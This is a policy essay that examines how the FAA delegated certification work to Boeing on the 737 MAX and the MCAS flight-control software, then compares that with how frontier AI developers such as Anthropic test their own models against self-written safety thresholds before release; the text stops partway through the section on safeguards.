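# Delegated aircraft certification after the 737 MAX as a precedent for AI developers' self-assessment

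## How aircraft are certified and what is delegated

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. Two of them crashed within two years, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for the US Congress, describes how a sensor on both flights fed false readings to flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had approved the design in March 2017. Boeing employees made many of the safety decisions behind that approval, acting on the FAA's behalf under an arrangement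 called delegation.

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models also judge whether their own products are safe, and for the most part no regulator has to agree before release. The MAX may be a warning to them, or delegation may be stricter than any system they now work under. Which of these is true depends in part on what the FAA delegated to Boeing and what it kept.

### From application to airworthiness certificate

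A new airliner needs three FAA approvals before it can carry passengers, apart from the licences that airlines and pilots need. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's factory and quality system for building copies of that design. An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft, identified by its serial number, and confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

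Most of the work of certification goes into the type certificate, and most of the argument about the MAX concerns it too. In 2019 the US Secretary of Transportation appointed five aviation safety experts to a Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) aircraft certification process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) describes the steps. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed design, focusing early on anything unusual, and then applies for the certificate. The FAA establishes the certification basis, the set of regulations that the design must meet. If the existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes a special condition, which is in effect a regulation for one aircraft model.

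The manufacturer next submits certification plans, which list the analyses, inspections and tests it will use to show that the design meets each rule. Inspectors check that the parts and test rigs match the drawings. The next step is the findings of compliance, which are formal decisions that the design, or some part of it, meets a stated rule. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to verify the manufacturer's data, and a final board confirms that everything in the plans is complete before the FAA issues the certificate.

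Under aviation law, the manufacturer, as the applicant, must *show* compliance, and the FAA must *find* it. The manufacturer must also sign a final statement certifying that it has met every applicable requirement, and it stays legally responsible for that statement. The FAA can delegate the finding to someone else, but showing compliance is always the manufacturer's job.

Even when the FAA makes a finding itself instead of delegating it, it relies on information the manufacturer provides early in the project. The FAA uses that information to decide whether the project is a new type or a change to an existing one, and which parts its engineers will examine in person. The information includes engineering assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot will react to a fault. The Special Committee noted that no regulation required manufacturers to disclose these assumptions to the FAA. In practice,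 the FAA learned of the critical ones when it reviewed the proposed methods of compliance, so its knowledge of them depended heavily on how closely its reviewers read those proposals.

### Changing an approved design

A manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft needs a new type certificate only if the changes in design, power, thrust or weight are so extensive that they require a substantially complete investigation of compliance. Otherwise, it can apply to amend its existing certificate. The FAA says an amended certificate usually takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type certificate.

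The "changed product rule" determines which edition of the regulations applies. By default, whatever the manufacturer has changed, and whatever those changes affect, must meet the edition in force on the day of application. The manufacturer may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that the part is unaffected, or that meeting the newest edition would not materially improve safety or would be impractical. Unaffected parts of the aircraft do not need to be reassessed.

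The FAA first certified the 737 in December 1967, and Boeing has been amending that certificate ever since. The Special Committee counted 13 amendments and thought this unremarkable, since Airbus had amended the certificate for its A320 family 43 times. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, with the 737-800 of 1998 as the baseline. Boeing's executives worried that they would lose ground to Airbus because of the cost and time needed to develop a wholly new aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

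The changes were still considerable. The MAX had larger engines, and because a 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which MCAS was meant to counter. In June 2012 Boeing gave the FAA a paper that listed 201 significant differences from the 737-800, by the House staff's count, and briefly mentioned MCAS among the software changes. The Special Committee reproduced a shorter list of 12 changes, with MCAS under "system revisions". The FAA reviewed the application and concluded that the changes were not extensive enough to require a new certificate.

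The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether that choice weakened the scrutiny, and every expert answered that a new certificate would have produced neither a more rigorous review nor a safer aircraft. Their agreement should carry somewhat less weight because many of those interviewed worked for the FAA, Boeing or the wider industry, and the committee described its own approach as collaborative rather than investigatory. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, was more critical in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule and that the rule worked for discrete changes, but that it dealt inadequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human factors (how pilots perceive and respond to what the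 aircraft does).

These views can be reconciled. MCAS was new, so it was open to examination under either kind of certificate, and the amendment route alone cannot explain why it was approved. But that route did not require an analysis of all the interactions across the whole aircraft. The Special Committee similarly asked for more attention to the interface between changed and unchanged parts, and to the effect of many changes over time.

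### How delegation grew

Private individuals have helped the US government inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessors began to appoint designees, who could approve certain things on the government's behalf. Some were engineers and inspectors employed by manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA its own power to delegate. Boeing used individual designees in parts of the 707 programme in the 1950s.

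Individual designees report to an FAA office, which assigns each one an advisor to monitor and rate their work. In the 1980s the FAA also began delegating to organisations, and Boeing certified the 777-300ER under such an arrangement in the early 2000s. In 1998 an FAA advisory committee, after consulting the industry, recommended a single, broader programme. The FAA adopted it by regulation in October 2005 as Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing moved to an ODA in 2009 and has used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

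One reason for delegation was the FAA's limited staff. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees across the industry, compared with some 1,340 staff in the FAA's entire Aircraft Certification Service. The FAA also acknowledged that it could not keep up with new technology alone, and it wanted its own engineers to focus on whatever was novel or critical to safety.

Congress mostly pushed in the same direction. After a 2012 act required the FAA to review its certification process, the agency widened ODA to cover noise certification, emissions data and maintenance instructions. But according to Elias, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs, and employee unions doubted that the agency had the resources for any expansion.

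The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further than any earlier measure, requiring the FAA to "delegate fully to the ODA holder each of the functions" in the company's approved manual (notes to *Title 49* of the U.S. Code). The FAA could limit a function only if it determined, through an inspection or other investigation made after the delegation, that safety and the public interest required it. It then had to work with the company to return the function to full delegation. If a company asked, the FAA also had to lift existing limits that it rated as low or medium risk, unless it had documented concerns about the company's performance.

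The act became law on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The FAA had certified the MAX 19 months earlier, so the act cannot have influenced that decision, although critics of delegation sometimes conflate the two. The act does show how Congress wanted the system to change. Congress removed the "delegate fully" wording in its December 2020 reform.

### Inside an ODA

The company that holds an ODA has a unit of people who perform FAA functions. The FAA must approve a procedures manual that lists the functions the unit may perform and the limits on them. In the rest of their work, the unit's members are mostly ordinary employees. When they act for the FAA, the agency treats them as legally distinct from their employer and expects them to decide independently of it. Boeing chooses its own unit members under FAA guidelines. It had 1,399 of them when the Special Committee reported,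 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing.

The unit oversees its own members, so the company does some of the supervision that an FAA advisor would do for an individual designee. A team of FAA specialists oversees the unit. The team audits the unit in detail every two years, reviews its work annually and decides what it may do on each project. For Boeing, the team came mainly from the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office in the Seattle area. According to Elias, the FAA's Seattle certification office, which deals primarily with Boeing, had about 40 staff, though the team also borrows people from other FAA offices.

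The FAA cannot delegate the approval of new or unproven technologies, special conditions, exemptions, departures from FAA policy, or claims that a design is as safe as a rule requires even though it doesn't literally meet the rule. For everything else, the FAA decides how involved to be based on the risk it sees and its confidence in the company. An item is "retained" if FAA staff will judge it and "delegated" if the unit will.

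At the outset, the FAA retained 58 of the MAX project's 93 detailed certification plans (62%) and delegated the other 35. It also retained 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests. This initial split is a poor guide to who eventually made the decisions, because the FAA passed more of the plans to Boeing as the project went on and it grew more comfortable with the design. The Special Committee considered this typical of a large programme. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, looking at the project as a whole, wrote that the FAA had delegated a "high percentage" of approvals and findings of compliance.

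The findings the FAA retained also took up staff time. The same Seattle office had to make those findings and supervise Boeing's unit, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the MAX. A short-staffed regulator has a reason to delegate work regardless of how well qualified the company is to do it.

### Is it self-certification?

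Two months after the second crash, Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the aviation panel of the House Transportation Committee, "This is not self-certification; the FAA retains strict oversight authority." According to the Fox Business article *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*, he argued that the FAA grants an ODA only to mature companies with a record of compliant designs, and that its own staff had been directly involved in reviewing the MAX, a review that included 297 test flights. The FAA still maintains that it has never let companies "police themselves or self-certify their aircraft".

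However, *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, a press account carried by AviationPros, described Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the delegation on the MAX "excessive" and concluded that it had eroded the FAA's oversight.

Elwell was right on the law. A unit member's finding counts as the FAA's finding, and the FAA can reconsider it, reverse it or withdraw the delegation altogether. The critics are concerned with practice, where one Boeing employee shows compliance on a delegated item and another accepts it, and the effectiveness of the FAA's authority depends on how closely its engineers follow the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took roughly this position: extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is properly engaged,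 but on the MAX the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. So "self-certification" is the wrong term for a plan that FAA engineers retained and examined, but it is nearly accurate for a delegated plan that none of them understood. The term would literally describe an AI developer that tests a model and then releases it on its own authority, since nobody in that process makes a finding for a regulator.

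### Design findings and airworthiness certificates

Press reports often confuse two powers that Boeing's unit has held: making findings of compliance about a design and issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. The dispute over MCAS concerns the first. For airworthiness certificates, the FAA explains, a unit member must inspect the aircraft, review its certification data and document the result, and the unit then sends the paperwork to the FAA.

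Inspectors check each aircraft against the approved design. If the design has a dangerous flaw, an aircraft built exactly to it will still conform, and every aircraft that leaves the factory will have the flaw. A sound design does not protect passengers if the builders left out some bolts. An AI developer's decision to release a model is much closer to judging a design than to inspecting an aircraft, because copies of a model do not vary the way aircraft on a production line do. When the FAA takes back or restores a manufacturer's power to issue airworthiness certificates, it changes who inspects the finished aircraft, but not who judges the design.

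## How the 737 MAX's flight control system passed certification

In the system safety assessment, the central document in the approval of MCAS, Boeing analysed how the system could fail, how bad each failure would be and how likely it was. Boeing wrote the assessment for an early version of the software that acted only at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended MCAS to low speed and gave it much more power over the tail. Boeing did not revise the assessment, and the FAA engineers responsible for judging the system's safety did not learn of the change.

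### What Boeing built MCAS to do

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. On a 737 the whole stabiliser pivots. A hinged panel along its rear edge, called the elevator, moves when the pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabiliser's angle so that the nose stays where they want it without constant pressure on the column.

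MCAS used the stabiliser to help the MAX meet US standards for how an airliner must handle in steep manoeuvres. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, without the software, the aircraft would have been at risk of missing those standards at high speed. The risk arose in the wind-up turn, a manoeuvre airline pilots have no reason to fly, in which a test pilot banks steeply and pulls the aircraft into an ever tighter curve. In such a turn, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, which changed the force the pilot felt on the column. The panel had no concerns about this high-speed function as long as nothing had failed.

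The panel did object that no regulation had anticipated a stabiliser that altered the feel of the column. It believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, the document in which the agency and a manufacturer settle how an unusual feature will meet the rules. Work on that paper would probably have revealed the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, leaving a pilot unable to raise the nose by pulling back on the column. This is a guess about a discussion that never took place, though the people making it certify aircraft professionally.

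Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because an earlier version flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have pointed MCAS out to the FAA's technical staff.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS's novelty. Southwest Airlines, a key customer, wanted its pilots to move from older 737s to the MAX without simulator sessions, which cost airlines money. At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not ask for more pilot training. The Columbian reported this decision in *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, an article about a timeline that the US Transportation Department's inspector general compiled in 2020.

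### Hazard classes and the probability calculation

Safety engineers sort failures into classes according to how bad the effects would be. The worse the class, the rarer the failure must be, and the more analysis the manufacturer has to do. These are the conventional limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
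| Major | Significantly smaller margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew that may no longer cope reliably, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

MCAS could fail by not activating when the pilot needed it, or by activating when it should not. Boeing classed the first kind of failure, the loss of MCAS, as minor. Its internal target for a minor failure was a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the FAA does not require a numerical analysis for failures in that class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that this was enough for a function the MAX needed to meet the handling rules. Under FAA guidance, such functions should be "safe and reliable", but Boeing did not consider that guidance during development and the FAA did not require it to.

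Unwanted activation was more serious, and Boeing's assessment included an MCAS failure that it classed as hazardous. The failure therefore had to be rarer than 1 in 10 million, but Boeing did not require the system itself to be that reliable. It took credit for the fact that an aircraft spends little of its time in some parts of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres within which it can fly. Boeing put the chance of the MAX being in the relevant part at 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two probabilities:

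1/10,000 (the system fails) × 1/1,000 (the aircraft is in that part of the envelope) = 1/10,000,000

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was therefore good enough, which is a thousand times higher than the limit for a hazardous failure.

The panel questioned the use of the 1 in 1,000 figure. The figure comes from the FAA's flight test guide, and the panel understood that it was meant to help select which handling tests to fly. Manufacturers do not normally use it to calculate whether a system is safe enough.

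The multiplication is also valid only if the same failure would be less than hazardous in the rest of the flight envelope, where the aircraft spends nearly all its time. On both flights that crashed, the unwanted activation came within minutes of take-off, when the pilots had not attempted any unusual manoeuvre.

The credit also made a simpler design easier to defend. Engineers who must show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10 million will usually want a second sensor to check the first, but they may be able to justify relying on one sensor if the requirement is only 1 in 10,000.

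### The extension to low speed

Boeing began flight-testing the MAX in January 2016. In these tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The speed trim system, an older function that MCAS was part of, could not correct this by itself. Engineers had already identified a possible tendency for the nose to pitch up near the stall before MCAS existed.

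To solve this, Boeing extended MCAS. The software used a table of values to determine how far to move the stabiliser. In Revision C of Boeing's software requirements, the table contained only values for high speed, as it had on the tanker. Revision D added values for low speed, and the FAA certified a version based on Revision E.

The most that MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees, because air flows over the tail more slowly at low speed and the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, told the US Senate that MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" (Hart, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*). Boeing had originally intended the software for extreme manoeuvres only, but it could now also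 act in normal flight conditions (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

Boeing left the system safety assessment at Revision C, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision. Boeing did not update the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case, and it considered the low-speed values already covered by the high-speed analysis. That reasoning might have been sound if Boeing had changed only the speed, but it had also changed how far the stabiliser could move and how often an ordinary flight might meet the conditions for activation.

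The inspector general's account differs slightly from the panel's. According to The Columbian, Boeing did revise a hazard assessment in 2016, after making MCAS more powerful. Both accounts can be right if Boeing reconsidered how severe an unwanted activation would be but did not include the result in the system safety assessment.

The panel also could not rule out that, after the extension, MCAS and the functions around it amounted to a stall identification system, which pushes the nose down to make a stall unmistakable to the pilot. If they did, a design in which a single failure could activate the system would not have been acceptable under FAA guidance. The panel asked the FAA to examine how the MAX behaved near the stall without these functions, which would help settle the question.

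### One sensor

MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Boeing had also not limited MCAS's total authority over the stabiliser. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up while the sensor was still giving a false reading, MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. In summarising its later review of the MAX, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim MCAS could apply as the first three safety issues.

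Boeing had considered repeated activation of the system and concluded that it was no worse than a single activation, because it assumed the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time. If the crew only partly corrected the trim, each activation would move the aircraft further out of trim.

The changed product rule, which spares unaffected parts from reassessment, helps to explain why the angle-of-attack sensors received so little attention. They were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS relied on their readings, so a sensor fault could now cause it to move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

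Boeing's analysis of sensor failures across the whole aircraft examined only the worst combination, in which the sensor on one side stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, and MCAS could not make the class any worse, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the software. The analysis therefore never covered what MCAS would do after a false reading from one sensor while the other was still working, a far more likely event than two failures at once.

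The inspector general's timeline appears to refer to the same analysis. The Columbian reports that Boeing accepted the catastrophic outcome because it judged it extremely unlikely, and that it treated the analysis as an internal document that it did not have to send to the FAA. The European regulator had already recommended, during its work on the MAX, that this type of analysis be included in the certification documents.

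### Four seconds

Boeing counted on the pilots to deal with an unwanted activation of MCAS. Under the company's own instructions for safe design, engineers were supposed to eliminate a hazard if they could, then consider protective features or warnings, and only after that rely on the crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed these instructions for MCAS. It also had the impression that Boeing's hazard assessments documented an existing design, when they should have helped to shape it.

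FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and another three to react. Test pilots are supposed to wait that long before they recover, so that the test does not make the aircraft seem safer than it is. Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that without difficulty. A full activation of 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds, so Boeing was assuming that the crew would step in before it was half complete.

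The panel found no studies to support the FAA's times. The three-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Those results might not apply to airline crews, but a NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance allows, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, unlike airline pilots on routine flights.

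Boeing also analysed the unwanted movement too much in isolation. A false angle-of-attack reading has other effects on the flight deck that could distract a crew from noticing the trim. The panel found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots respond to a false reading, although on those aircraft such a reading did not set off MCAS. Boeing had not formally validated these assumptions for the MAX or assessed the crew's full workload. No one designed a human factors test for MCAS, because Boeing had not identified it as subject to the rule on equipment that flight crews use.

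Boeing's choice of input for one formal test could make a failure look milder. Regulations require a manufacturer to show that an aircraft remains controllable when it is out of trim after three seconds of unwanted stabiliser movement. Boeing used the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gave 0.6 degrees of movement. The MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second would have given 0.81 degrees. The faster rate was realistic to test because a failure could move the stabiliser at that speed without any command from the pilot.

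Hart pointed out that the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed faced the same failure and handled it. Their success shows that the failure was survivable, which partly explains why Boeing could regard pilots as an adequate safeguard, but it does not validate the four-second figure. The safety assessment depended on practically every crew responding in time. Boeing also expected the MAX's pilots to be experienced on the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

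In a hazard assessment it revised in 2016, Boeing concluded that an unwanted activation of MCAS would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, because the pilot would be unable to regain control. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure connected this conclusion to a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". According to The Columbian, Boeing did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA for review.

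The safety assessment that Boeing did submit also omitted its assumptions about pilot reactions, Gates reported. An FAA engineer reading it would not have seen that Boeing was counting on pilots to react within four seconds, or that its own analysis predicted the loss of the aircraft if they took 10. Yet the four-second assumption largely determined how severe the failure looked on paper. Insurance Journal (2020) noted that this assumption allowed Boeing to give MCAS a less critical rating and so avoid more complex safety assessments.

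### What reached the FAA

The Joint Authorities Technical Review spent two weeks reading the certification documents held by Boeing. It concluded that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned from them how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the documents it delivered under them, to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. One of the outdated documents was the preliminary system safety assessment, which is supposed to show early in a project that a proposed design can meet its safety targets.

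Even a diligent reader would have had trouble fully understanding MCAS from Boeing's documents. Because the MAX was an amended design, Boeing had produced many of them by revising those for the previous 737. The description and safety analysis of MCAS were spread over several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of the analysis without enough evaluation. The panel found that nobody had analysed MCAS as one complete function, from the sensor to the stabiliser to the crew. It wanted such an analysis, though it did not insist on a separate assessment for every piece of flight control software.

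The FAA also received the functional hazard assessment much too late to influence MCAS. Such an assessment lists the ways a function can fail and classifies each one, so it belongs near the start of a design. The FAA received only a summary, at about the time the agency authorised its own certification flight tests. The full analysis, including important assumptions, was in internal Boeing papers called coordination sheets.

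Boeing briefed some FAA personnel on MCAS, but the panel could not find out what those briefings covered, so its conclusion that the agency was poorly informed rests mainly on the written record. The inspector general's inquiry provides some of the missing detail. According to The Columbian, Boeing presented MCAS "briefly with limited details" in its earliest meetings with the FAA. Gates adds that later briefings mentioned the low-speed extension but played down its significance.

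Only some FAA offices knew about the extension. The agency's test pilots knew because they were flying the aircraft in the summer of 2016. The engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment did not know, and neither did the official who agreed in early 2016 that Boeing could remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. That official believed the system was still as Boeing had originally designed it.

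Because the description of MCAS was removed from the manual, the FAA's Flight Standardization Board was not fully aware of the system. The board decides what training pilots need for a new aircraft, and it could not properly judge whether to require training on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the board would not even have known its information was incomplete. The review also found no formal process for getting all the specialists concerned to agree before the description was removed.

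### How the MCAS documents passed to Boeing

At first the FAA kept the safety documents that covered MCAS for its own staff, but later it delegated them to Boeing's unit.

According to the inspector general's figures, reported by The Columbian, the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 plans (32%) in late 2013, 79 of 91 (87%) three years later, and all 91 by March 2017, the month it approved the aircraft. The Special Committee counted 35 of 93 at the start, perhaps because the list of plans kept changing, but in both counts the FAA first kept most of the plans. The 87% that Boeing's unit held by 2016 included the plans for flight controls and the stabiliser, and therefore MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

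The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less comfortable with this growth than the Special Committee had been. It said the FAA did not appear to widely let a company's unit accept certification plans, although the panel had not exhaustively compared other manufacturers.

The FAA's growing confidence in the design of MCAS was based on outdated information. The engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment recommended that the FAA grant Boeing's request to take over the work. He told the inspector general's staff that when he made this recommendation, he had not known that MCAS had been made more powerful.

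The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems plausible, but retaining review of the documents would not have been enough by itself. An FAA engineer had an out-of-date version of the safety assessment before the agency delegated it. To catch the problem, he would have needed an updated assessment or a flight-test colleague to tell him how the aircraft now behaved. The FAA's Boeing office was also short of engineers, which limited how many questions its staff could ask.

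### The inspector general's audit of 2021

The timeline compiled by the inspector general's office made no recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). The office's full audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, followed in February 2021. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. They attributed the FAA's "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limitations in that process and in its guidance, made worse by poor communication.

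One limitation was that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to the auditors quoted by Gates. The June 2013 decision on how to present MCAS therefore mattered more than a choice of words normally would, because Boeing's description of a system helped determine how closely the FAA would examine it.

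The auditors also found that the FAA began its own detailed analysis of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. It questioned Boeing at a series of meetings in early January 2019, and several FAA certification engineers said that this was the first time anyone had given them a complete account of the software. The resulting draft report concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS, or its interactions with other systems, from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March. They never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

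The audit led to 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. They include a process for manufacturers to notify the agency of changes to safety assessments, and new guidance on how quickly pilots can be expected to react. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two as open. One is to update the changed product rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other is to set firmer procedures, including written records of approvals, for the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate a new aircraft.

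## How frontier AI developers assess their own systems and what the law requires

Although the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, Boeing still needed the agency's approval before airlines could carry passengers on the MAX. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can release a new model in the United States without a regulator's approval. Instead, a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, a policy it wrote itself. It then adds safeguards, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, which reports on the tests and risks.

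One of these developers, Anthropic, released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The steps leading to that release show how the procedure works and how much of it depends on the company's own judgement.

### Testing for weapons capabilities

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, 2026), the version of its safety framework that took effect in July, sets out four thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential.

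The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Three weeks before Opus 5.5, Anthropic released another model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes their evaluations, most of which Anthropic ran in-house. Some of the biological evaluations were automated, and people ran others. The automated tests for CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting how viral shells would package. For some tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of a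 model, which has no safeguards, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have answered.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 because the model performed only modestly differently from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

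This reasoning partly resembles the amendment of a type certificate, because it relies on a judgement about an earlier model. Anthropic was more thorough in one respect, because it tested the new model across the whole range instead of exempting the parts it considered unaffected. But the conclusion is no more reliable than the judgement about the earlier model, which Anthropic had written that it held "with some uncertainty".

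The thresholds are also much less precise than the hazard classes in aviation. A hazardous failure must be rarer than 1 in 10 million flight hours, and although how Boeing reached that figure was questionable, the Joint Authorities Technical Review could check the arithmetic. CB-2 has no such figure. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so two competent reviewers could read the same results and disagree about whether it has.

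A result for Mythos 5.1 shows how much discretion this leaves developers. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version could plan and run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy to distinguish between models and because its targets were simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but the same company chose the test, set the range and decided that a score within it did not settle the question.

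### Measuring the speed of AI research

Another threshold in the RSP concerns AI systems that can automate research, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic worries that such systems could speed up progress so much that the other dangers would all develop very quickly. A model reaches the threshold if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

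Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. The company gives an example in which developers normally increase computing power threefold in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9 (normal progress in one year)

9 × 9 = 81 (progress in one year at double the rate)

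Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. The rate of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

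Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research but still far from replacing its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. That finding depends on an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) assessed an earlier model against a previous version of this threshold and wrote that ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

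Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. The July revision addressed a case raised internally, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which fits the threshold's stated purpose of identifying the start of a runaway process. It also means that AI could be doing a great deal of a company's research while the company's models remain below the threshold.

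Anthropic must obtain a full external review of its risk assessment only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the published version of the assessment omits information that outside readers would need. The company decides whether these conditions are met, though a group of trustees who elect part of its board can also ask for a review.

Anthropic invited outside testers before it released Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two: Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and examined whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its work could support the company's finding but was not a second finding of the same kind.

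### Safeguards and the decision to release

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so its policy requires protections that include classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content) and security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions). It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 and its predecessor.

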